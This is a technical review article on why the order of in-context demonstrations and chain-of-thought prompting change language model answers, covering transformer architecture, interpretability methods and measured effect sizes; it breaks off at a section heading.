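# Why example order and chain of thought change a language model's answers: what can and cannot be explained

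## What is a prompt effect, and what would count as explaining one?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Essentially all current ones are transformers, a design introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The text a user supplies is the prompt. A prompt effect is a change in the model's output that comes from rewording or rearranging the prompt without changing the task.

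One such effect comes from the order of examples. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, show a model a dozen lines, each with a sentence, an arrow and an arbitrary label. "The soup was cold and the waiter rude" is labelled "bar", and "A gorgeous evening with old friends" is labelled "foo". The last line is a new complaint with no label, and the model completes it with "bar". Each labelled line is called a demonstration. In-context learning means performing a task that the demonstrations specify, without changing the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.

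Shuffling the labelled lines shifts the model's preference between the two labels, an effect called order sensitivity. A person sorting complaints from compliments would have no reason to answer differently after the shuffle. Gao and Gao measure the preference by the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. A margin of 2 nats means that the model gives the correct label about seven times the probability of the other. Shuffling leaves the average margin unchanged, but on half of the prompts it moves the margin by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of more than 2.7.

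The other effect comes from having the model write out its working. Suppose a shop has 7 boxes of 12 pens and sells 29 pens, and the question is how many are left. If the prompt allows only the answer, the model has to write 55 immediately to be correct. If the prompt includes an instruction to work step by step, the model can first write that 7 times 12 is 84, and then that 84 minus 29 is 55. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought, and on many problems, usually harder than this one, models answer better when they produce it.

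### How a transformer gets from prompt to answer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reports that "Colosseum" takes four tokens in the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The transformer looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, and the running total at a token is that token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it.

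A layer combines attention with a small feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. Only attention carries information from one token to another, so the order of the demonstrations can affect the answer only through attention.

Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. At token $i$, a head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream. For token $i$ and every earlier token $j$ it also computes a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. It scores the match between the query and each key, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the values in proportion to the weights:

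$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}, \qquad y_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key, and $W_O$ is a learned matrix that turns the result into an addition to the residual stream. The middle step, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights that always add up to one. With two tokens in view, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Because of this fixed total, a head still spreads its full attention over the tokens in view when none of them match. The formula is part of the architecture, the fixed design of the network, while the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values are learned weights.

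The sums stop at token $i$ because of the causal mask, the rule that a token can draw information only from itself and earlier tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual implementation, which sets the score of every later token to minus infinity so that the exponential turns it into a weight of zero. In a list of demonstrations, the vectors at the first line are therefore the same whatever comes after it, while the vectors at the last line may contain information from all the others. Swapping the first and last lines can change the vectors at both.

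Apart from the mask, nothing in the formula depends on token order. Shuffling the earlier tokens without changing their vectors only reorders the terms of the sum, so the total stays the same. Designers therefore add a position encoding, a signal for where each token stands. In the textbook version, it is a second vector added to the token's own before the first layer. The best-known current scheme, rotary position encoding, instead rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the score reflects the distance between two tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) describes another design. Some recent models, including Kimi K3, have no position encoding in the layers that attend to the whole text. Those layers get position information indirectly, from neighbouring layers that mix nearby tokens.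 Because designs differ, a claim about what "the architecture" implies has to name the part it relies on.

After the last layer, a step called the unembedding converts the vector at the last token into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it yields one next token. The surrounding software appends that token to the text and runs the model again. Every pass uses the same number of layers and depends only on the weights and the text so far. In the pen example, a model that answers at once has to get from the question to 55 in a single pass, but a model that writes its working already has "84" in its input when it reaches the subtraction.

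### Induction heads

The best-known mechanism inside a trained transformer completes patterns. If token A came right before token B earlier in the text, and A appears again, the mechanism raises the probability of B. Elhage and colleagues found it in networks with two attention layers and traced it to a pair of heads. A head in the earlier layer copies the identity of the previous token into each token's residual stream, so the vector at B now includes the information "preceded by A". A head in the later layer, called the induction head, has a query at the second A that matches this information, so it attends to B and copies it forward. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the induction head's keys depend on what the earlier head wrote.

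*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines how much of in-context learning induction heads account for. The team followed 34 transformers through training and measured in-context learning broadly, by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This ability appears abruptly, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads form in the same window. When the team altered the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement came at that time too. They suggest that a looser version of the same mechanism, which matches tokens that are similar but not necessarily identical, also accounts for most in-context learning in large models. They rate the evidence for this as strong and causal in small attention-only networks, but mainly correlational in large models.

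Exact matching would not be enough for the soup-and-waiter prompt, because the new complaint may share no words with the old ones. Gao and Gao find something close to the looser version in three models of three to four billion parameters. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence (complaint or compliment, say) into the residual stream of the label that follows it. About ninety heads in the upper layers, which they call readers, then compare the class of the new sentence with those stored classes and copy out the matching labels. Together these heads form a circuit, which is a set of components and connections that carries out a particular computation.

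### Three kinds of explanation

One can always, in a sense, give a complete account of a single answer by recording every multiplication in the forward pass. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) treats such a trace as a formal proof that this input gives this output, but a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. The trace also covers only one prompt. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) offer a more useful standard in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. An explanation of a prompt effect should therefore let us predict something about how the model will respond to a prompt that nobody has tried.

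An explanation from the architecture rests on facts that hold whatever the weights are. For example, because of the causal mask, the vectors at the first demonstration contain no information about the second. From facts like this, a researcher can work out which information can reach which token in any new prompt without running the model. These facts do not determine the direction of the effect, because architecture alone never forces a prompt effect. If every weight in a transformer were zero, the mask would still be in place, but the output would be the same for every prompt, so order would have no effect. Architecture can only limit what the weights can do, or make some outcomes much easier to reach than others.

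An explanation from training accounts for why the model ended up with these weights rather than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that three things shape a language model: the task it trained on (predicting the next word), the text it trained on, and its architecture. It therefore predicts that a model will do better when the correct answer is itself a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability ought to be irrelevant. As predicted, GPT-4 reversed a sequence of words correctly 97% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one. With this kind of explanation, we can make predictions from how common a format, task or answer is in the training text, without looking inside the model. But it doesn't identify which components produce the error. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*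 (2026) expresses the hope that a theory of learning could close that gap by explaining how internal mechanisms develop.

An explanation from a circuit says what the weights of a particular trained model do. It can be far more exact, and Gao and Gao put theirs to a numerical test. Let $N$ be the number of demonstrations and $n$ the number whose class matches the new sentence. Give each non-matching label a score of zero and each matching label a score of $L$, and let $C$ stand for the pull of everything else in the prompt, mostly the very first token, where these heads put the attention they do not spend on labels. The softmax then fixes the share $m$ of a head's attention that lands on matching labels:

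$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + C}$$

This is trivial as algebra. The empirical claim is that $L$ and $C$, fitted once for each head, still describe that head when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them on prompts with twelve demonstrations. The law held for prompts with a single demonstration per label, with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen3-4B and 0.04 in Llama-3.2-3B. It failed for prompts with eighteen demonstrations, where the errors were 0.15 and 0.13, above the limit of 0.07 they had set for that test. Each head turned out to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for matching labels, which extra demonstrations divide up. The law also predicts only where attention goes, not what the model answers.

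These kinds of explanation can overlap within one mechanism. Gao and Gao sort the links of their circuit into those that the architecture forces and those that it leaves to training. They count two links as forced: the need for somewhere to put leftover attention, and the storage of each sentence's class at its label. They say training determines which heads carry out the mechanism, how many there are, and how reliably it stays inactive when there is nothing to retrieve. The models differ on this last point, since on prompts where no label repeats, Llama still produces a label 67% of the time and Qwen 10%. But the two forced links are not equally forced. The first follows from softmax weights adding up to one, which is true of any transformer, even one with random weights. The second is not required by the softmax or the mask, because a network could store the class at the line break after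 the label, which is just as visible to later tokens. Three separately trained models store it at the label, which is good evidence of a strong tendency but doesn't show that the architecture requires it.

### The tools for looking inside

Activation patching is one of a few methods used to support claims about circuits. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an internal value called an activation, and puts it in the corresponding place during a run on another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues take the activation at "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and insert it into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", which changes the model's answer from Rome to Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the direction of patching matters. Inserting a value from a run that shows the behaviour into one that doesn't tests whether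 the value is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting the value in a run that shows the behaviour tests whether it is necessary.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution and measuring what changes. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, while the more careful one replaces it with its average over many prompts. When Gao and Gao ablated twenty of their reader heads, the margin fell by 0.74 nats, while ablating twenty random heads from the same layers barely changed it.

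A probe is a small model, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict some property from an activation, such as whether a sentence is a complaint. If the probe succeeds, the information is present at that point in the network, but the network may not use it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding before the last layer to show which token the model would favour if it stopped there. In a workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues, a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the pairs man and woman, king and queen, actor and actress, and then "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several intermediate readings, but the model's final prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

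Sparse autoencoders are used because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) gives the standard form. An encoder maps an activation $x$ to a longer list of features, $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$, where ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and a decoder reconstructs an approximation $\hat{x}$ from $h$. Training minimises $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$, which favours accurate reconstructions that use few features at a time, in the hope that each feature then stands for one concept.

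### The strong claim, and what would refute it

The strong claim is that nobody can yet explain either effect from the architecture. Recent papers still start from something like this claim. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) write that what drives the gains from chain of thought "remains unclear". In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) say the field knows what models are sensitive to, such as the order of demonstrations, but not why.

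If the claim means only that no prompt effect follows from the architecture by itself, it is true but uninteresting. No later discovery could change it, because a transformer whose weights are all zero gives the same output for every prompt. The claim is worth testing only if it means that facts about the design do not predict the pattern of the effect. This version would be refuted if someone derived a pattern from the mask, the position encoding or the number of layers, found it across separately trained models, and made it shrink or vanish by changing only that part of the design. Explanations based on training would also have to fit the same evidence less well.

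Ok and Lee come close to running such a test on a related effect. In multiple-choice reading questions, 21 models scored nearly 15 percentage points higher on average when the passage came before the question and options than when it came last. The mask may be the reason, because when the options come first, the model processes them without any information from the passage. Ok and Lee compared this explanation with two others, unfamiliar formatting and forgetting the options. Models recalled the options at least as well when the passage came last, which counts against forgetting. The evidence against unfamiliar formatting is weaker. The gap was the same before and after instruction tuning, the later training stage that teaches a model to follow requests, but both versions had already learned from the same ordinary text, where passages may well tend to come before questions.

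Models without a causal mask showed almost no gap, though they also differ in size and training. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that kept the same weights and the passage before the options, but blocked attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell from 69% to 42%. But the final token can attend to the passage in either order, and the mask does not explain why trained models make so little use of that attention. The experiment also reorders whole parts of a prompt, while the strong claim is about demonstrations that all have the same form.

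For chain of thought, the corresponding design fact is that each token gets a fixed number of layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta survey proofs that transformers that can write intermediate tokens are strictly more powerful than those that can't. These proofs concern what transformers could compute with some setting of their weights. They would count against the strong claim only if trained models gained from written steps mainly on problems too deep for one forward pass, and gained little on the rest.

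Such an account has to accommodate a result from Wang and Wei, who gave models finished chains of thought with the sentences in random order and found that accuracy hardly changed. Even with all the words scrambled, accuracy stayed well above the level without any chain. If the benefit came only from taking steps in sequence, neither result should occur. But their models were reading an existing chain, and writing one may draw on the extra passes in a way that reading does not.

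## How much do example order and written-out reasoning change a model's answers?

An explanation of either effect has to fit its measured size, including the tasks and models where it is small or absent. The first detailed study of example order was *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* by Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021). They gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by a new review to label, and tried all 24 orders of the four examples. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy, and others gave about 50%, no better than guessing.

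Larger models' accuracy varied less with example order, but only on some tasks. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 0.6 percentage points. On telling subjective sentences from objective ones, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points. With most bad orders, the model gave one label far too often. Correcting for this bias raised accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between orders, so the bias can explain only part of the effect.

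### Order compared with the choice of examples

A spread of several points is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, compared it with the spread that comes from using different demonstrations altogether. For each of fifteen models and seven datasets, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried each set in ten orders, always on the same 500 test questions. This gives a grid of accuracies $a_{ij}$, where $i$ is the set and $j$ is the order. They summarise the grid in two ways:

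$$\text{order spread} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_j(a_{ij}), \qquad \text{selection spread} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \operatorname{std}_i(a_{ij})$$

The order spread is the standard deviation across the ten orders of one set, and the selection spread is the standard deviation across the ten sets in one order. The sets contain different examples, so Li and colleagues defined "the same order" by sorting each set by label and then alphabetically, and applying the same shuffle to every sorted list.

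On average the order spread was 1.97 percentage points and the selection spread 2.25. Shuffling the demonstrations therefore mattered almost as much as replacing them. These are the values for some of the models, averaged over datasets:

| Model | Order spread (points) | Selection spread (points) | Selection ÷ order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 2.23 | 2.45 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.30 |
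| Llama 3, 8B | 2.77 | 3.93 | 1.42 |
| DeepSeek Distill, 1.5B | 3.62 | 3.64 | 1.01 |
| Gemma-3, 27B | 1.57 | 2.62 | 1.67 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.34 | 1.98 | 0.85 |

In Li and colleagues' figures, three open models have a larger order spread than GPT-5 Nano, although they describe GPT-5 Nano as apparently the most order-sensitive model they tested. Relative to selection, order did matter more for GPT-5 Nano than for any other model (last column).

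The effect of order also varies so much between tasks that a model's average is not very informative. Nearly half of the 8B Llama model's average comes from one of the seven datasets, DBPedia, where the model sorts short descriptions into fourteen categories. Its order spread was 8.8 points there but 1.1 on GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. GPT-5 Nano showed a similar difference, with 6.1 points on DBPedia and 1.0 on GSM8K.

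A spread of one point also doesn't show that some orders are better than others. Suppose reordering turned 100 of the 500 answers into coin tosses and left the rest alone. Accuracy would then vary across orders with a standard deviation of five questions, or one percentage point, even though no order would have an advantage on new questions. Gao and Gao found something similar in their circuit study, where shuffling changed the margin on individual prompts but not the average margin.

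One can test whether some orders are really better by choosing an order on one set of questions and trying it on another. Li and colleagues did this with 128 orders, choosing on 1,000 development questions and testing on 500 others. For Llama-3.1-8B on DBPedia, the average order scored 32.6%, the chosen order 63.7%, and the best order in hindsight 64.3%. Almost all of the advantage carried over, so some orders really were much better on this task. On GSM8K, the same model scored 65.8% with the average order, 66.9% with the chosen one, and 69.6% with the best in hindsight, so less than a third of the apparent advantage carried over. Li and colleagues report that their search recovers over 95% of the best possible accuracy on tasks where the model writes out a solution, but here an order picked at random already recovers about 94.5% on average.

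### Does the order effect fade with more demonstrations?

Adding demonstrations to a prompt reduces the effect of their order in some experiments but not in others. When Lu and colleagues gave GPT-2 models more demonstrations, accuracy improved but the spread between orders stayed high. Later studies of models with longer prompts found that order mattered less on classification tasks as demonstrations were added. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite those studies in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* and test whether the pattern also holds when the demonstrations are worked solutions to reasoning problems. They measured the standard deviation of accuracy over five random orders of the same demonstrations, using up to 128 of them. The standard deviation stayed low on classification tasks but rose with more demonstrations on reasoning tasks such as number theory.

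When they repeated the reasoning measurements with a fresh sample of demonstrations, the trend was weaker. With solutions taken from the dataset, the spread was larger in the longest prompts than in the shortest for three of four models. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, it rose from 0.83 points with 16 demonstrations to 1.58 with 90. With solutions the models wrote themselves, the spread was larger in the longest prompts for only one of the four. Each spread is also a very rough estimate because it comes from only five orders. If five orders yield a standard deviation of 1 point, a 95% confidence interval for the true value is about 0.6 to 2.9, so several of these rises could be chance.

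The two kinds of task differ in the length of their demonstrations as well as in the need for reasoning. A worked geometry solution can be about thirty times as long as a demonstration from the banking queries that Chung and colleagues use for classification. Their result is good evidence that findings from classification don't automatically apply to worked solutions, but weaker evidence that order sensitivity generally grows with the number of demonstrations, or that reasoning causes the growth where it occurs.

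### Ways of finding a good order

If researchers understood why an order works, they could write down a good one for a new prompt. Existing methods mostly try many orders and keep those that score well. Eight demonstrations can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the methods differ mainly in how they score an order and how many they try.

Lu and colleagues wanted a score that needs no labelled data beyond the demonstrations themselves. They let the model continue each of the 24 prompts, which produces new made-up inputs, and pool these inputs into a test set without labels. The model then labels the pool under every order. If $p_m^v$ is the share of inputs that receive label $v$ under order $m$, the score of that order is the entropy of its labels:

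$$H_m = -\sum_v p_m^v \log p_m^v$$

Lu and colleagues score each example order by how evenly the model's answers are split between the labels. With two labels, an even split scores 0.69 and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.20. They keep the four orders with the highest scores, because bad orders tend to produce one-sided answers. (A second version averages the model's uncertainty on each input instead.) For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews, accuracy was 66.8% for an average order, 81.8% for the selected orders, and 86.1% for the four orders that turned out to be best. But the score doesn't explain why an order makes the answers one-sided, and it would mislead on a task where nearly all the correct answers share a label.

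With labelled data, one can score orders by accuracy directly. Batorski and Swoboda (2026), in *PLR*, use accuracy to learn which orders are likely to be good. They rely on the Plackett–Luce distribution, a standard model of rankings, which gives each demonstration $i$ a number $\theta_i$ and fills the prompt from the front. For an order $\pi$ of $n$ demonstrations, where $\pi_r$ is the demonstration in place $r$,

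$$\Pr(\pi) = \prod_{r=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\theta_{\pi_r}}}{\sum_{s=r}^{n} e^{\theta_{\pi_s}}}$$

At each position, the probability that an unused demonstration comes next is its $e^{\theta}$ divided by the sum of $e^{\theta}$ over all unused demonstrations. If three demonstrations have $e^{\theta}$ values of 2, 1 and 1, the first opens the prompt half the time. For each task separately, the method starts with equal $\theta$ values, samples orders, measures their accuracy, refits $\theta$ to the most accurate fifth and repeats.

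With eight demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 73.1% accuracy over five classification datasets using the original order and 77.4% using the learned one. Random search with the same number of candidates reached 75.9%, so about two thirds of the gain came from trying many orders. Selecting orders by the two entropy scores gave 73.3% and 73.9%, little better than the original order. But Batorski and Swoboda describe those scores as favouring confident predictions, whereas Lu and colleagues select for high entropy, so the comparison may not be a fair test of Lu and colleagues' method.

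These results may offer a clue to a mechanism. A single Plackett–Luce distribution can't express a rule such as "if A comes first, B should come second", because each demonstration's number stays the same at every step. A mixture of four such distributions can express such a rule, but on average it did about as well as one. This could mean that the quality of an order depends mostly on which demonstrations come early, and less on particular combinations. It could also mean that the search tried too few orders to find the useful combinations.

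Pham, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, come closer to using a mechanism. They found that prompts with the same first and last demonstrations tend to have similar final-layer vectors at the last token, from which the model computes its next token. The first demonstration usually matters more. Their method therefore ignores the order of the middle demonstrations and searches only over pairs of first and last. Five demonstrations have 120 orders but only 20 such pairs, and eight have 40,320 orders but only 56 pairs. Pham and colleagues report accuracy comparable to a full search's, in at most 8% of the time a full search takes. They trace part of the similarity to the causal mask, so here a fact about the architecture does shorten the search. However, they still have to score the candidates to find which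 demonstration should come first.

Chung and colleagues choose an order without running the model that will answer. A separate embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together, gives each demonstration a vector $e_i$. They then look for a path through these vectors with short steps and gentle turns. The turn at demonstration $i$ is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it:

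$$\theta_i = \arccos\left(\frac{(e_i - e_{i-1}) \cdot (e_{i+1} - e_i)}{\lVert e_i - e_{i-1}\rVert \, \lVert e_{i+1} - e_i\rVert}\right)$$

As a control, they built paths from the same demonstrations, again prioritizing short steps but with sharp turns. With 16 geometry demonstrations, GPT-5.2 scored 80.4% on the smooth order and 72.7% on the sharp one, so order could still matter substantially in a large commercial model. With 128 demonstrations, the gap shrank to 75.1% versus 74.5%, which again counts against a general rule that order matters more in longer prompts.

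Of these methods, this rule comes closest to an explanation because it yields a prediction before anyone tries the prompt. But its predictions are not always right. With 128 geometry demonstrations, the smooth order did slightly worse than the original one (75.8%). The vectors also come from a different model than the one answering. Chung and colleagues support the rule with an analogy to textbooks that introduce ideas gradually, but they do not identify anything inside the answering model that makes a smooth order easier to use.

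### Where written steps help

Research on chain of thought began with prompts that contained worked solutions. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few sentences of reasoning between each demonstration's question and answer, and the model then wrote similar reasoning for the new question. On GSM8K, this substantially outperformed demonstrations with only questions and answers. Later studies often left out the worked solutions and told the model to think step by step.

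Chain of thought's success on arithmetic encouraged people to use it for almost any task that seemed to need thought. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, tested whether that was justified. They searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers, which gave them 1,218 comparisons. The average gain from chain of thought was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, accuracy averaged 56.8% with chain of thought and 56.1% without.

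Published comparisons may favour positive results, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 datasets. They found the same pattern, with gains of up to 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of competition problems, but little or no gain on questions about common sense or everyday language. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, as much as 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. The equals sign helps show where the gain comes from, but it is a poor guide to when to ask for written-out reasoning, because a user can't know in advance whether the response will contain one.

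They then tried to find which part of the work the written steps improve. A model first translated each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program for a word problem. Then the model either answered immediately or worked through the plan in writing, or a computer program executed the plan. Most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing, not from having it, especially in mathematics. Executing the plan with a program was usually better still. Written steps therefore seem to help mainly with carrying out operations and keeping track of the results.

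The number of steps in a task does not by itself predict how much a chain of thought helps. Sprague and colleagues found no overall improvement on MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require the model to chain several facts together. If a chain of thought helps because a single forward pass can't fit in enough steps, we still need to explain why several steps of arithmetic exceed the limit while several steps of fact-finding apparently don't. But StrategyQA, whose questions mostly require everyday knowledge in several steps, showed a significant gain in 10 of the 14 models.

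Written reasoning can also make answers worse. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* draws on psychological research to identify three kinds of task where both people and language models do worse when they reason in words. In one of them, the accuracy of o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, was 36.3% lower than that of GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the whole gap can't be attributed to the reasoning. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) makes the comparison within a single model, though on a much narrower task. GPT-4 had to rate robot behaviour as people would, and its correlation with people's ratings fell by 0.15 when the prompt required reasons before the score. When simply asked to think step by step, GPT-4 had sometimes given no reasons or given them after the score.

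### Models that already reason by default

In 2022, researchers asked what a model gained from an instruction to reason. By 2024, Sprague and colleagues note, systems such as ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps on reasoning problems without being told to. To get a direct answer, they had to tell the model to answer immediately. For such models, the measured gain is how much worse they do when prevented from reasoning, which doesn't show that adding "think step by step" to an ordinary prompt would improve their answers.

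Newer models often write a separate thinking segment before the answer. Chung and colleagues switched this segment on and off in two Qwen3 models, with 128 worked demonstrations in the prompt. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 73.1% on geometry with thinking on and 65.8% with it off. On number theory, it scored 91.3% with thinking on and 88.2% with it off. On questions about detective novels, thinking didn't change this model's score but raised the smaller model's score by 2.6 percentage points.

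For the mathematics tasks, the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step" whether thinking was on or off, so the model could write its working in the answer even with thinking off. The differences of three to seven points therefore measure what a thinking segment adds to ordinary written steps. Measuring the effect of the instruction would require running the same model in its thinking mode with and without those words. For models that reason by default, the evidence so far supports a warning against suppressing reasoning on mathematical problems, but not the old advice to ask for reasoning.

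### Which prompting rules carry over

The rule that written steps help with calculation has held up well across models and prompts. Wei and colleagues found the gain with solutions written by different people, with three further sets of eight demonstrations, and with the demonstrations in different orders. Sprague and colleagues found that much the same kinds of task benefited whether or not the prompt included demonstrations. The size of the gain varies a lot between models, but one can usually predict from the task whether it will be substantial.

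Advice about where to put the demonstrations is less dependable. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) tested an unchanged block of five demonstrations in four positions, using ten open models and eight tasks. The positions were the start and end of the system prompt (the general instructions that come before the user's message) and the start and end of the user's message (the end being after the question). Averaged over models, the start of the system prompt improved results most on the four classification and multiple-choice datasets they compared.

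But the best position for the demonstrations differed between models, even within one family. On a news classification task, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 did best with them at the start of the system prompt, while the 70-billion-parameter version did best with them at the end of it. On a set of science questions, the largest Qwen model did slightly better with the demonstrations after the question than at the very start. The causal mask is a reason to expect late demonstrations to do worse, as late passages did in Ok and Lee's experiment, but these exceptions can't be predicted from it. Cobbina and Zhou also found that moving the demonstrations to the end changed over 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without making them more accurate.

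A particular order carries over worst of all. When Li and colleagues used the best order for GSM8K on MATH, accuracy averaged 14.5%, compared with 14.8% for an average order and 18.8% for the best order on MATH. This is a weak test, though, because the two datasets had different demonstrations. Li and colleagues reused only a shuffle of the demonstrations' alphabetical positions, and there is no obvious reason why the same shuffle would suit both datasets.

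Lu and colleagues ran a stronger test by keeping the demonstrations and changing the model. The same order gave 88.7% accuracy in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% in the 0.8-billion-parameter version. Across all 24 orders, the rankings for the GPT-3 models with 2.7 and 175 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. How well a pattern of labels worked, such as alternating positive and negative, also varied between models. Models within each of these families share the same basic design and differ mainly in size and learned weights. The mask and the position encoding may help explain why order can matter at all, but they can't explain why one order is good and another bad, since the good orders changed while the basic design stayed the same.

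## How much of the order effect follows from the architecture?

Order can affect a transformer's output through the causal mask or the position encoding. Nearly all current models have a mask, many layers and some source of position information, so it is easier to start with a one-layer model without position encoding and then add the other parts.

### Where order enters

With one layer and no position encoding, shuffling the earlier tokens leaves the output at the last token unchanged. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, describes such a layer as processing a set rather than a sequence. *Position Coupling* (2024) shows that such a model can't do addition. For example, it would give the same output for "12 + 3 =" and "21 + 3 =", which contain the same tokens but have different answers.

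A model that ignored token order couldn't learn from demonstrations. If "foo" and "bar" each label six sentences, swapping the labels throughout leaves the same tokens in the prompt, so the model would give the same answer. A useful model has to register which label follows which sentence, and whatever allows this can also make its answers depend on the order of the demonstrations.

Adding a second layer is enough. Suppose a prompt consists of three tokens, a, b and c. Let each token's vector be a single number, with a = 6 and b = c = 0, and let every token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens. If we ignore the residual stream for now, each layer replaces a number with the average of all the numbers up to that point:

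| | Order a, b, c | Order b, a, c |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 6, 0, 0 | 0, 6, 0 |
| After layer 1 | 6, 3, 2 | 0, 3, 2 |
| After layer 2 | 6, 4.5, 3.67 | 0, 1.5, 1.67 |

After one layer, c has the value 2 in both orders. But the first token has the value 6 in one order and 0 in the other, because it can attend only to itself. In the second layer, c averages over the first layer's values, including the first token's, so its value depends on the order. The same can happen with demonstrations in a real prompt.

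This route depends on the attention mask. *On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) proves that a transformer without position information ignores token order, however many layers it has. The proof is by induction. If reordering the tokens only reorders the vectors entering a layer, then it only reorders the vectors leaving that layer. But this assumes that every token can attend to every other. With a causal mask, the induction step already fails at the first layer, as the table shows.

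Position encoding can also make a model's output depend on example order, even in a single layer. With rotary encoding, the attention score between two tokens depends on their distance, so moving a demonstration closer to the question changes how strongly the question's tokens attend to it. Removing the causal mask from such a model would therefore not make its output independent of order.

The two routes also interact. Rotary encoding is supposed to provide only distances, but Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found that trained models' attention also depends on absolute position. One reason is the softmax. If the score depends only on the distance, $f(i-j)$, the attention weight is

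$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{\sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}}$$

and the sum in the denominator has more terms at later tokens. By removing the mask from trained models, Ruscio and colleagues estimated that it accounts for 49% to 80% of this dependence at the first five tokens, depending on the model. Beyond the first 25 tokens there is little of it left, so it probably matters little for most demonstrations in a long prompt.

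The other reason is that the first token can attend only to itself, so its vectors depend only on which token it is. Many heads put most of their attention on it. Llama and Mistral models automatically start the input with a fixed token, but the Qwen2.5 model in the study does not, so its first token is whatever opens the prompt. In two of that model's heads, the identity of the first token explained 91% and 86% of the variation in the main component of the output. If the demonstrations begin with different words, changing which one comes first could affect everything after it. Opening every prompt with the same instruction would avoid this.

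### Reading the options before the passage

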